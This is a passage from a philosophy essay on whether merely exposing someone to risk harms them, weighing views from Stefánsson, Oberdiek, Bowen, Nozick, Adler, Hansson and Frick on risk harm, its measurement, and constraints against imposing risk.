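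This neatly answers Rowe's example, but it creates a serious problem. The mere possibility of a perfect prediction removes the risk, whether or not anyone makes one. In a deterministic world, everything that will decide which ball comes up is already there when the balls begin to tumble. If an ideal reasoner could know all of it, ball 13 has a probability of either zero or one from the start. It would be zero in every case where Adam survives, so there would be no pure risks. Yet Stefánsson believes that pure risk can be harmful whether or not determinism is true.

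Much therefore depends on what the reasoner *could* know. Bowen faced a similar problem about informed desires and suggested asking what a reasonably informed person would want. If Stefánsson said that the reasoner knows only what people can now find out, then a faster camera and a better computer would make Adam safer without anyone touching the machine, and Perry's complaint that harm shouldn't depend on the state of our knowledge would apply again.

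A better option is to suppose that the reasoner knows whatever any being could find out, given the laws of nature. Perhaps nothing could ever measure twenty tumbling balls precisely enough, or do the calculation before the draw. Some uncertainty would then remain however clever people were and whatever equipment they had. This might preserve a risk in Deadly Bingo, but not in Roulette after the cylinder had stopped, because the rescuer found out all she needed by looking. On this reading, the best possible judgement was that the gun would not fire, so Shooter exposed Target to no risk when she pulled the trigger.

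In a note, Stefánsson mentions another possibility, "Humean chances", which Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer have developed. Roughly, these are the probabilities that belong to the best overall summary of what happens in the world. A simple summary of how revolvers behave would include the figure of one in six, even if determinism is true and each result has a sufficient cause. So there would be a risk in Roulette after all. But the figure would hold because of a pattern across many cases, nearly all of which have nothing to do with Target, and it is difficult to see how those cases could have made her night worse. Relative frequencies raise the same problem. If ten per cent of women with a certain heart condition have a heart attack, that is very bad for the ten per cent, but it is not obviously bad for the others.

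The heart condition, by contrast, is a physical fact about the woman who has it. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and it would be fragile in a deterministic world. Perhaps being at risk is a harm because it is a kind of fragility. This may be the best way to explain how danger could exist in a deterministic world, but fragility is not the ideal reasoner's probability, because a reasoner who knew all the facts would know that the woman would never experience enough stress to kill her. This account also leaves open whether an unnoticed weakness makes anyone's life worse, the same difficulty as with Bao's heart.

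### Oberdiek's reasonable person

Oberdiek rejects both purely subjective and purely objective accounts. According to Simons, the book *Imposing Risk* describes subjective accounts as "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". A driver who ignores a warning light and sincerely believes that his brakes are fine imposes only a small risk by his own estimate, but we want to be able to blame him for imposing a larger one. Objective accounts are "suitably normative but insufficiently practical", mostly because nobody can say which reference class to use.

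Oberdiek's alternative is "epistemic contractualism". Contractualists judge conduct by whether people could justify it to one another. Oberdiek applies the same test to descriptions of risk, so people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to those affected. They must look into the relevant facts with reasonable care before they act, but they needn't know what no reasonable person would have discovered, because moral rules are meant to guide action.

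This gives Oberdiek a way to choose a reference class. According to JOTWELL, the rule is that we must give a risk its "gravest characterization". The owner of a West Virginia coal mine can't defend the mine by citing the low risk to everyone who lives in coal country, but has to consider the higher risk to the miners. Simons agrees, but asks where this stops, since the risk is even higher for miners who are inattentive, already ill, or choose not to use their safety equipment.

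Simons also doubts that we can always separate the people who impose risks from those who bear them. Oberdiek defends the rule partly by arguing that a pedestrian who never drives is more vulnerable than a driver. But most people are drivers on some days and pedestrians on others. If everyone imposes similar risks and shares in the benefits, always choosing the description that makes a risk look worst may be too restrictive.

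These problems concern how demanding the standard should be, and Oberdiek may be able to solve them. The standard seems to be the right kind for judging agents. Shooter had no reason to think that the next chamber was more likely to be empty than any other, so she has to answer for a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Handfield and Pisciotta also think that evidential probability is the right kind for deciding whether someone acted wrongly. People aren't negligent if they cause an accident that nobody could have foreseen, but they may be if they cause the same kind of accident after the danger has become known. And if we later discovered that physical laws had made it impossible for a gun to fire on a certain night, we would still criticize the person who pulled the trigger, because that person didn't know it couldn't fire.

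It is much less clear that such a standard can show that the victim is worse off. When the mine owner replaces the risk figure for coal country with the one for miners, the owner has more to justify, but the mine is as dangerous as before. If the harm to the miners depended on which description was fairest, a fairer description could make them worse off than a less fair one, even if both were accurate.

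Oberdiek's best reply is probably that the harm is a loss of acceptable options, and that evidence helps to determine which options are acceptable. It is unreasonable to lie down in front of a revolver that might be loaded, even if it turns out to be empty. But this reply depends on whose evidence counts. Target's bed was a reasonable place to sleep given her own evidence, but not given Shooter's. Given the evidence of a rescuer who had looked into the cylinder, it was reasonable again, at least for that round. We have good reason to use the evidence Shooter had or should have had when we judge her, but no similar reason to use it when we ask how well things went for Target.

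The evidence can also mislead in either direction. Adam's bench was safe, but any reasonable person in Beth's position would have thought it dangerous, so on Oberdiek's account Adam lost an acceptable option. In a contrasting case, an actor points a stage pistol at a colleague during a rehearsal. Everyone has checked it with proper care, but by a freak accident one of its six chambers holds a live round. The round doesn't fire. By the reasonable person's standard, the actor imposed almost no risk, so the colleague lost almost nothing. It is right to blame Beth and not the actor. But if either victim was worse off for having been in danger, it was surely the colleague, who could actually have been shot.

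### What each view needs

If Oberdiek used objective probabilities instead, the account would no longer imply that the blank harmed Adam. But as Rowe notes, it would face the objections from Deadly Bingo. Rowe also points out that people usually can't tell what objective risk they are imposing, so an objective account would give them little guidance about how to act.

Lazar's account has much the same difficulty if the damage to Bruce's security depends on Allie's evidence. Bruce was in the building in both versions of the case, and his position was equally desperate. Her evidence affects how badly she treats him, which was Lazar's main concern, but apparently not how secure he was.

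Anyone who thinks Bao's heart made her worse off than Carol must appeal to an objective probability, since Bao and her doctors all had good evidence that she was healthy. That probability must also be compatible with determinism. If it was already settled on Bao's thirtieth birthday that she would die in a car accident at forty, then on the fullest description of the facts her heart was never going to kill her, and she was as secure as Carol. The expected-welfare view has the same problem.

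Placani's view is much less vulnerable to these arguments. Placani describes risk partly in terms of frequencies, but Rowe replies that Beth's act may be an affront to Adam's dignity whether or not there was any objective chance of her shooting him. If the affront is a harm, it doesn't matter how we settle the reference class or whether determinism is true. But for the same reason, the harm comes from the affront rather than the risk. The same is true of Adler's later view, which leaves an injury to dignity as the only harm a pure risk would normally involve.

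Finkelstein says that the risk must be objective, so all of Perry's questions about frequencies apply to that view. A desire theorist may not need objective risk. Target might simply want nobody to point a loaded revolver at her. Shooter clearly frustrated that desire, whether or not determinism is true and even though the chamber under the hammer was empty. But unless she wants this for its own sake, the objection about derivative desires still applies.

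## What happens to the harm once the outcome is known

Anyone who gets shot was at risk of being shot a moment earlier. If exposure to risk is a harm, she seems to have suffered two harms, the exposure and then the wound. In Roulette, Target is only exposed to the risk, so the case doesn't show what happens when we combine the two. Bowen argues that combining them gives the wrong answer about how much harm people have suffered, and that this is a problem for any view on which risk is a harm, however the view explains that harm.

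### Two victims of the same shock

In Bowen's case, Threatener exposes two people, here called Ines and Omar, to a risk of the same electric shock. Ines has a 0.5 chance of getting the shock and Omar a 0.25 chance. If both escape, anyone who thinks that risk is itself a harm should say that Ines suffered the greater harm, which is plausible. If both get the shock, their injuries are the same, but Ines has also suffered the greater risk harm, so on this view she has suffered more harm overall. Yet most people would say that the two had suffered equally. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem.

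Suppose the shock is a harm of 100, and the exposure is a harm of 100 multiplied by the probability of the shock. Ines suffers 50 from the exposure and 100 from the shock, or 150 in total, while Omar suffers 25 and 100, or 125. Bowen admits that this is a crude way to measure risk harm, but Ines will have the larger total on any measure that rises with the probability.

Threatener may well have *wronged* Ines more, as Bowen readily accepts. This is easy to confuse with the claim that she suffered more harm, so it helps to consider a case without a wrongdoer. Suppose lightning injures two hikers equally, one on an exposed ridge and the other in a valley. It would be very odd to tell the hiker from the ridge that she was harmed more because the lightning had been more likely to strike her.

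The totals can also be equal when they shouldn't be. In a note, Bowen compares a smaller risk of a greater harm with a greater risk of a smaller one. For example, a 0.2 risk of a harm of 100 and a 0.5 risk of a harm of 80 both give a total of 120 if the harms occur. Someone who loses a leg could then have suffered no more harm than someone who loses a foot, just because the foot had been in more danger.

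Bowen argues that Ines and Omar seem equally harmed even when we ask explicitly about all the harm they suffered, so we are not thinking only of the shock. Finkelstein and Placani have the same intuition about similar cases, but they also think that risk can harm, so they need a way to avoid the conclusion that the totals are unequal.

### The absorption reply

Finkelstein says that if the injury occurs, "the disvalue of the risk harm is absorbed into the loss in welfare". Ines suffers a harm of 50 and Omar a harm of 25 if they escape the shock, but each suffers a total harm of 100 if they get it.

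Placani accepts this reply and explains that something like it is necessary because a broken limb shouldn't count as a worse harm if somebody first put the limb at risk. Without it, we might also count the break together with an endless series of increasing risks that led up to it. Suppose a tree is slowly tipping over a sleeper, and the chance that it will hit him is 0.25, then 0.5, then 0.9, and then it hits him. If the injury is a harm of 100 and each risk is a further harm in proportion to its probability, he has suffered 25 + 50 + 90 + 100, or 265. We could make that total as large as we liked by checking the tree more often, but if the injury absorbs the earlier harms, the total is 100.

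Bowen first objects that nothing explains why risk harm should last only when the injury doesn't occur. We can't say that the injury shows the risk was 1 all along, because by the same reasoning escaping injury would show the risk was 0, and a pure risk would then do no harm.

The second objection concerns how much harm the shock adds. Ines suffers a harm of 50 if she escapes the shock and 100 if she gets it, so getting it leaves her 50 worse off. Omar's figures are 25 and 100, so getting it leaves him 75 worse off. Bowen takes the outcome harm to be just this difference. On that understanding, the same shock does Omar more harm than Ines because he had been in less danger. This seems even stranger than the unequal totals that absorption was meant to prevent.

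Perhaps the shock is a harm of 100 to each of them even though it doesn't leave either of them 100 worse off. A woman who shoots someone whom a third person would otherwise have shot clearly harms her victim, even though the victim would have been no better off without her. Similarly, the harm of exposure might pre-empt part of the harm of the shock. Bowen replies that we would still need to know why it does so, and doubts that there is a good answer.

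### One loss in two stages

Finkelstein could perhaps give a better answer by comparing Ines and Omar with how they would have been had Threatener left them alone. This is a suggestion on Finkelstein's behalf and doesn't come from Bowen or Placani. By that comparison, both lose 100 if they get the shock. Ines loses 50 when the danger begins and another 50 when the shock comes, while Omar loses 25 and then 75. The shock adds less to Ines's loss because more of that loss had already happened, not because the shock is a lesser injury for her.

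An asset can lose its value in stages, and the stages add up to the total loss. Suppose two people each own a bond that will pay $100 tomorrow, and news arrives that the borrowers may default and pay nothing. One bond now has a 0.5 chance of default and is worth about $50. The other has a 0.25 chance and is worth about $75. If both borrowers default, the first owner loses about $50 more and the second about $75 more, so each has lost $100 in total. Adding the earlier fall in price to that $100 would count it twice and wrongly put the first owner's loss at $150.

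The reply also gives a principled reason for absorption, since the exposure and the shock are two parts of one loss. It handles the tipping tree too, because when the chance of injury rises from 0.25 to 0.5 we add only the increase. The sleeper loses 25, another 25, then 40, and finally 10 when the tree hits him, which adds up to 100 however often we check. The reply also fits Finkelstein's remark, quoted by Rowe, that imposing a risk lowers the victim's "baseline welfare". The injury then lowers it the rest of the way.

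But a bond that loses half its value on bad news regains it when the borrower pays. If Ines's exposure is the first half of a loss of 100, she gets those 50 back when the danger passes. The three ways of counting give these totals once the outcome is known:

| | Ines, shocked | Omar, shocked | Ines, unhurt | Omar, unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add risk harm and outcome harm | 150 | 125 | 50 | 25 |
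| Absorption | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| One loss in two stages | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

So the harm of a pure risk would be temporary. Stefánsson thinks Beth begins to harm Adam when she starts her lottery machine. On the two-stage account, that harm would end when the machine drew a harmless ball. In Roulette, Shooter cut ten years from Target's life expectancy by threatening to fire, then restored them by pulling the trigger on an empty chamber.

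A temporary harm, such as an hour of toothache, can still be real. Someone might say that being in danger is a harm of this kind, and that Target's life will always have contained a bad second. If so, people who are injured were also harmed by being in danger beforehand, and we have to add that harm to the injury.

Suppose two women lead otherwise identical lives and die at forty of the same heart defect, which neither knew she had. One had been in danger from it for ten years, while the other developed it the morning she died. If danger makes life worse while it lasts, the first woman had the worse life. I doubt many people would accept this unless they already think that Bao, whose heart might have killed her at any time, had a much worse decade than Carol. In Roulette the danger is so brief that the difference would be too small to notice.

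The two-stage reply therefore works only if a dip in someone's prospects doesn't count, in the end, towards how well her life went. But if it doesn't count for Ines when she gets the shock, it is hard to see why it should count when she escapes. In that case, the survivor of a pure risk has got back everything she lost, which is very close to the outcome view.

### A thousand people

The same difficulty arises in a large group. Suppose, in an example that is also not Bowen's, that a company's activity exposes each of 1,000 people to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million. On average, one of them will lose the money, so the expected total loss is $1 million. Each person's expected loss is $1,000, so if exposure is itself a harm of that size, the 1,000 exposures add another $1 million. The total expected harm is then $2 million, although people are expected to lose only $1 million.

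The $2 million figure could lead to bad decisions. It would make a $1.5 million device that removed the risk seem worth buying, even though each of the 1,000 people would be paying $1,500 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000.

Absorption hardly helps here, even though it gave equal totals for Ines and Omar. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one person loses the money. Her $1,000 of risk harm is absorbed into her loss of $1 million, but the other 999 people still have $1,000 of risk harm each. The total is then $1,999,000, only $1,000 less than before. Absorption removes the double counting only for people who suffer the loss, and they are a small share of those exposed when the risk is small.

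The two-stage account gets the right total. At first, each person loses $1,000 in expected wealth, or $1 million in total. When they learn who has lost the money, 999 people regain $1,000 each, and the unlucky person loses a further $999,000. These gains and the further loss cancel out, so the total remains $1 million. But it is right only because the people who escaped end up having lost nothing.

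A defender of risk harm might count the extra million on the grounds that danger is bad in addition to the losses it leads to, but that extra harm would need its own measure. The second million in the example is the possible loss multiplied by its probability, so it is a forecast of the first million and doesn't measure any additional harm.

### Which views can add the harms together

Bowen presents the magnitude problem as applying to every view on which risk is itself a harm. It looks much worse for some of these views than for others, depending on whether the supposed risk harm is a share of the outcome harm or a separate loss.

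The double-counting objection applies fully to the expected-welfare view, which treats the harm of a risk as a share of the possible loss. Adding that share to the loss itself counts the same thing twice. The objection also applies to views that measure the harm by what an insurer would charge. Defenders of these views probably have to accept the two-stage account and admit that the harm of a pure risk doesn't last.

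Bowen considers whether a desire theorist could do better. If Ines wants to be safe only because she doesn't want the shock, that might explain why her desire for safety stops mattering once she is shocked. But, as with Target, frustrating a derivative desire doesn't seem to harm her when she escapes, either. If she wants safety for its own sake, nothing explains why the shock should absorb the harm of being at risk. The desire theorist should probably give up the claim that it does. Someone who wanted to be safe for its own sake and also wanted not to get hurt got neither, so it isn't strange to say that she lost more than a person who only wanted not to get hurt.

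Oberdiek can also add the harm of the risk to the harm of the injury in some cases. A walker who steps on a hidden trap has lost two different things, a safe path and the use of her leg. But if losing the safe path matters to her only because she might get hurt, adding the two harms counts the injury twice.

The dignity view seems best able to accept a separate harm. Bowen imagines Placani replying that there is only one harm to dignity, which the outcome harm absorbs. But a greater risk plausibly shows greater disrespect whether or not the shock follows, so Ines would still be harmed more than Omar. Placani may not need to avoid this result, though. Suppose two people each lose a finger, one because a machine was faulty and the other because a colleague tampered with it. If unnoticed disrespect can make a life go worse at all, the colleague's victim has suffered a further harm. Lightning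 involves no disrespect, so on this view the two hikers are harmed equally, which is the right result.

Lazar accepts that the harms add up. If Allie blows up the building and kills Bruce, his death doesn't cancel the complaint he would have had about the risk if he had survived, and the damage to his security is a further harm. Bowen says in a note that treating security as part of well-being brings back the magnitude problem. Lazar would presumably answer that this view gives the right result. Suppose Allie kills Bruce with a revolver that has 1,000 chambers. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more gravely if she loaded 999 of them than if she loaded one.

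Derek Parfit disagreed about cases of this kind. Lazar suggests that the intention to kill an innocent person for no reason is so bad that it makes the difference in risk hard to notice. This may be right about how wrong the act is, but it doesn't show that Bruce suffers more *harm* when there are more bullets, which is what Bowen denies. Bruce dies either way, and the other 999 chambers seem to make no difference to how things went for him.

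Lazar could make the extra harm easier to believe by making it small. If lost security counted as a harm of 2 for Ines and 1 for Omar, their totals would be 102 and 101, and we might overlook that difference when both have just had a severe shock. But then Target lost very little, and the harm is too small to explain why her right against Shooter is so weighty, as it was on the desire view.

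## How a constraint against imposing risk would work

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule that limits what people may do to one another even when breaking it would do more good, such as a rule against killing one person to save two. Target's right against Shooter seems very weighty, but a constraint that protected her from every risk would also stop people from driving past her house. If exposing people to risk harms them, then a constraint against harming people forbids driving, flying and cooking in a block of flats. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

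The problem of how to constrain risky acts remains even if risk is not a harm. A constraint that forbids only injuries is little help to a driver who is about to set off, because she can't know whether she will injure anyone. If she must avoid everything that might injure someone, she has to stay at home.

### Nozick on boundaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) treats people's natural rights as boundaries that others may not cross without permission. He asks how likely an act must be to cross a boundary before it violates the person's rights. Perhaps the required probability should be lower for worse harms. We could then say that an act violates a person's rights if it imposes at least a fixed amount of expected harm on them.

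It is hard to decide how large an expected loss the constraint should allow. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. A limit of a penny would rule out nearly everything, because at the US transport department's rate of $14.2 million for each death prevented, a penny corresponds to a chance of death of about one in 1.4 billion. If we set the limit higher, we have to explain why taking a penny violates a right when imposing a much larger expected loss doesn't. Nozick suspected that any line along the scale of probabilities would look arbitrary unless it fell at zero or one. A better theory would start from some other consideration, but he knew of none that worked.

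Nozick distinguishes three ways of treating a risky act:

- Others may prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
- People may do it if they compensate anyone they actually injure.
- People may do it if they compensate everyone they expose to the risk.

Paying only the injured is much cheaper to administer, but victims who die can't collect. Nozick suggests people could sell their claims in advance. If a factory has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and his estate would receive $1 million if it did, a company might pay him up to $1,000 now for the right to that money.

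Nozick doesn't think we should let people do anything they like as long as they pay compensation, mainly because of fear. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if someone tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month jumping at noises. Even if the attacker compensated his victim, nobody would compensate all the others who had been afraid. This argument can cover Shooter's game even though Target felt no fear, because people would sleep badly in a society that allowed such games. But fear can't be the only reason to prohibit risks. Nozick also imagines a man who punishes suspected criminals after consulting tea leaves. If he did this once every ten years, hardly anyone would worry, but others would still be entitled to stop him.

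Prohibiting a risky activity can also harm the people it restricts. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and if others forbid him to drive, he has to pay for taxis. Nozick's principle of compensation requires the people who gain safety from the ban to compensate him for this disadvantage. They owe Shooter nothing, since a ban on Russian roulette doesn't put her at a disadvantage compared with other people. The principle also provides a rough test of some bans. If the extra safety is worth less to the public than driving is to him, the public won't be willing to compensate him, and he is allowed to drive. But this test weighs benefits against burdens, and it doesn't identify a level of risk that violates anyone's rights.

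### Ignoring very small risks

Governments already base some decisions on probability thresholds. In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) calls a rule "de minimis" if it makes a decision depend on whether the probability of some outcome falls below a low threshold. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed certain cancer-causing food additives only if they added no more than one in a million to a heavy consumer's lifetime risk of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency used the same figure to decide which abandoned waste sites didn't need cleaning up. Engineers often built levees to withstand any flood with at least a one per cent chance of occurring in a given year.

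Adler argues that no plausible moral theory clearly supports such thresholds for an official who is perfectly rational and conscientious. If the official wants to do the most good and weights each outcome by its probability, a possible disaster counts for less as it becomes less likely, but it never suddenly stops counting.

A threshold looks more natural in a theory of constraints, since trivial risks plausibly wrong nobody. Adler's counterexample is a man who plays Russian roulette on someone for thrills, using a bomb with a one in ten million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills her, he has surely wronged her. Limiting the threshold to people who don't intend to put anyone at risk would handle this case, but not Adler's second one, in which a factory releases a chemical that is harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, whom it kills. In one version the chemical also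 greatly improves their health while they live, and in the other it does them no good. If the chance that any given person has the mutation is below the threshold, the rule excuses the factory in both versions, although it should at least matter whether the chemical benefited the people it killed.

Some scholars have defended thresholds by arguing that nobody could trace a death to a risk below them. Adler replies that this matters to a court, which has to find out who caused a death, but not to a regulator, whose job is to prevent deaths. A low threshold also may not solve the problem of paralysis. Adler puts the chance that his own driving will kill a pedestrian and himself at one in a million or more, so a rule against all risks above that level would still forbid him to drive.

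The best defence of risk thresholds is that officials have limited time. An agency that screens out tiny risks can study the larger ones properly. But some thresholds would do far more harm than the saved effort could justify, such as one that ignored any cancer risk below one in ten. To find out whether a threshold is worth using, we would apparently have to compare its results with those of the full calculation, which is the work we wanted to avoid. Adler concludes that some de minimis rules are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for telling which. On this defence, an agency can use a threshold without claiming that the risks below it wrong nobody.

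### When small risks add up

Suppose a rule permits any act with no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. A company performs 1,000 independent acts, each with exactly that chance of killing a different person. The chance that everyone survives is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. So although the rule permits each act, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one death, and on average one person will die. If all 1,000 acts endanger the same person, that person has about a 63 per cent chance of being killed.

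The obvious remedy, applying the threshold to the company's whole course of conduct, works only if the acts belong to a single project, and often there is no natural unit over which to add up the risk. The risk from someone's driving might be well below the threshold over a day and well above it over a lifetime. And if 1,000 different people perform one act each, nobody's conduct exceeds the threshold, though the danger to the public is the same as if one person had performed them all.

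Nozick saw that banning every act in such a group would be needlessly strict, since some could continue without much danger. But someone has to choose which ones, and without a government nobody has the authority to do so. A government might allow mines and railways but prohibit roulette with a many-chambered gun, even if all three put passers-by at the same risk. It would then be deciding by what the activities are good for.

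### Weighing benefits against expected harm

A constraint can take account of benefits directly, for example by permitting a risk only if the expected benefits exceed some multiple of the expected harm. This would make it stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. McCarthy's proposed right against risk works in roughly this way, since people may infringe it for a sufficient good.

In Adler's example, a polluting process saves $70 million a year compared with a cleaner one but kills ten more people a year. If we value each life at $6 million, the expected harm is $60 million, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours the process. If benefits have to be at least twice the expected harm, the process would need to save $120 million, so the constraint forbids it. If the process saved as much but were a hundred times less dangerous, the expected harm would be $600,000 a year, and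 the constraint would easily permit it. But if the savings also fell a hundredfold, to $700,000, the constraint would forbid the process again, however small the risk to each person.

A rule of this kind handles repeated risks better. If each of 1,000 acts produces at least twice as much benefit as expected harm, so do all 1,000 together, and it doesn't matter how we divide them up. But like McCarthy's theory, it has trouble with Russian roulette played with a million-chamber revolver, since someone who greatly enjoyed the game might claim it was worth more than twice the expected loss.

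In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm argues that thresholds and non-absolute rights both face serious practical problems. Holm thinks the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. One practical problem with non-absolute rights is that a driver would owe something to everyone she passes if, as McCarthy thinks, people owe compensation even for justified infringements. Nozick considered using central records to net out what people owed one another every few months, but thought the cost would be enormous.

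### Exchanging risks fairly

Weighing totals also lets a benefit to some people justify a risk to others. A factory owner's profits could outweigh the danger to neighbours who gain nothing. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when other considerations override it. Hansson answers that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A cyclist accepts some danger from delivery vans and gets deliveries in return. Target gets nothing from any practice of playing roulette on sleeping people. Even if all the housemates secretly played on one another at equal odds, none of them would benefit.

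The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death so that they could pursue their own aims. Nozick objects that children who die from these risks never get the benefits that adults do. Those who reach adulthood can impose the same risks on other children, but that does not help the ones who died. Hansson's requirement that the system benefit each person may help answer this objection, since children also gain from ambulances and food deliveries. But a child who dies at three has gained very little, so the claim must be that the system offered her good prospects.

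Adler doubts that the exchange of *risks* is what matters. If people endanger one another equally but the activity does them no good, they have no good reason to accept the danger. And someone who bears more risk than the others may have no complaint if she benefits enough from the activity. So a person isn't compensated just because others bear similar risks, though this may help show that nobody is taking advantage of her. Hansson can accept most of this, because the test already requires an advantage as well as fairness.

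### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists judge an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people may object only on their own behalf, and we compare their objections one at a time without adding them together. One person's objection to dying therefore outweighs any number of objections to a mild headache. Oberdiek applies the test to risk by asking whether each person could reasonably reject a principle, given its benefits and burdens for that person.

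Such a test could be very restrictive. Amish farmers who avoid modern transport seem to have a good reason to reject any principle that lets motorists endanger them. In JOTWELL, Simons describes Oberdiek's reply that we should consider the principle that permits *all* activities with the same balance of risks and benefits. The farmers presumably do some of these activities themselves, so they benefit from being free to impose such risks, even if they never benefit from cars. Simons finds this promising but worries that it may again allow benefits to be added up across people. A farmer whose own activities are very safe gets little from that freedom, and it is tempting to answer his complaint by pointing to what everyone else gains.

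Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that contractualists can't avoid adding up benefits across people. They can refuse to do so in a few unusual cases, such as choosing between one person's life and other people's headaches. But almost all accidental harm comes from ordinary activities that put others at some risk, and if contractualists refused to add up benefits there too, nobody could do anything. Fried concludes that we have to let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Whether she is right depends partly on whether people may complain before or after the outcome is known, because an objection to a tiny chance of death is much weaker than an objection to dying.

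### One death or a million small risks

Suppose a city of a million people has to choose among four policies, each of which will kill one person on average:

| | Highest risk to any one person | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | certain death | 0 |
| One person dies, chosen at random | one in a million | 0 |
| Each person faces a separate one-in-a-million risk | one in a million | about 37% |
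| There is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies | one in a million | 99.9999% |

An official who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no preference among these policies. If we judge them ex ante, by each person's prospects, the policy that kills a named person is clearly the worst for someone, and the other three are equal. If we judge them ex post, by how everyone would fare in each possible outcome, killing a named person is equivalent to killing someone at random, since one person dies either way, but a small chance of losing the whole city is very different from both. Neither method determines how much a larger number of deaths should count, and Scanlonian contractualists give numbers no weight at all.

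Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) defends the ex ante approach, and Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains and criticises the argument. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If we use the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. Judged ex post, each of those children has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so we should use the first vaccine. Judged ex ante, no child has a complaint that strong, because each faces only a small chance of death.

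Frick asks what we would do for one child, Ann, if we considered only her interests. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, and the safe one 8, so we should give Ann the riskier vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, which we couldn't say if we had used the safe vaccine. Frick's approach also helps avoid forbidding ordinary activities that carry some risk, such as flying. If enough people fly, a crash will almost certainly kill someone eventually, and the ex post version seems to let that person's complaint rule out flying altogether.

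Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 people hostage in glass boxes, one of them made of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but will crack, disfiguring the people inside. On a scale where full health is 10, disfigurement leaves them at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you must save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that anyone might be in the ordinary one. Shooting at it gives each hostage an expected 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each about 9.52, because one person escapes unhurt and 25 end up at 9.5. Frick's view therefore favours killing the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the glass is opaque.

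Frick could answer that all 26 hostages, thinking only of themselves, would prefer the gamble. This is a serious answer, since it is somewhat odd to refuse everyone what they would choose. But we know that one of them would choose differently if she knew where she was.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, turn this thought into an argument. Two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with poor sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other almost blind, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get perfect sight. This gamble has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so it is better for both ex ante. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would lose from the gamble, she should choose the equal medicine,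 because it is more important to help the child who would be worse off than to give the other one perfect sight. She doesn't know which child would lose, but she knows that she would choose the equal medicine whichever child it was. They argue that it is therefore irrational for her to choose the gamble just because she doesn't know.

The argument doesn't apply to Ann on her own. Teresa would use the riskier vaccine if she knew it would work for Ann, but not if she knew it would fail, so she wouldn't make the same choice in both cases. But in a large group, she can be practically sure that someone will die, even though she doesn't know who.

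This argument seems strong to me where we would choose the same option whoever the victim was, but it is less clear that we would do so with ordinary risks. If we knew that next week's traffic would kill a particular woman, and we could save her only by stopping all traffic for the week, someone who compares complaints one at a time would probably have to say we should stop it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve wouldn't have to, because they don't hold that every gain to the worst off outweighs every gain to others. Judging outcomes permits the traffic if its combined benefits can outweigh a death, but this requires adding up benefits in the way Scanlon's contractualists reject.

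If we judge prospects, we also have to explain why accident victims should be compensated. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't show why people hurt by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If we only had to justify a small risk to the woman, and we did, her claim to compensation when the car hits her needs some other basis.

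### Where risk harm makes a difference

Most of these disputes don't depend on whether exposure to risk is a harm. People who hold the outcome view can still try to minimise expected deaths or accept McCarthy's right against risk. Frick doesn't need to say that the riskier vaccine harms the children it saves, only that their prospects matter when we choose. Hansson's test and Oberdiek's contractualist standard don't require exposure to risk to be a harm either.

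Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example assumes that the figures for the two children are complete. If being at risk made a child worse off, we would have to subtract something from the gamble's figures, even for the child who ended up with perfect sight. That would usually make the gamble look worse. Finkelstein, who also counts a chance of a benefit as a benefit, would have to add something back for that chance.

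Risk harm matters more to a constraint against harming. On the outcome view, a careful driver might harm someone, and we need a theory of when she may take that chance. If exposure to risk is itself a harm, she will almost certainly harm people slightly on every journey. A defender of risk harm therefore has to explain why she may drive, and can't do so by pointing out that everyone will probably get home safely. The defender could argue that small harms are easy to justify, but not if they think that taking a penny without permission violates a right.

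Whether imposing a risk is itself a harm also matters to Nozick's question about whom to compensate. Nozick thought it plausible to compensate everyone exposed if imposing the risk already crosses a boundary, perhaps because they know about it and are afraid. A pure risk causes no fear, so anyone who thinks the driver owes money to people she passed without their noticing needs some other reason, such as that the exposure itself harmed them.

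## Whether courts should compensate people for exposure alone

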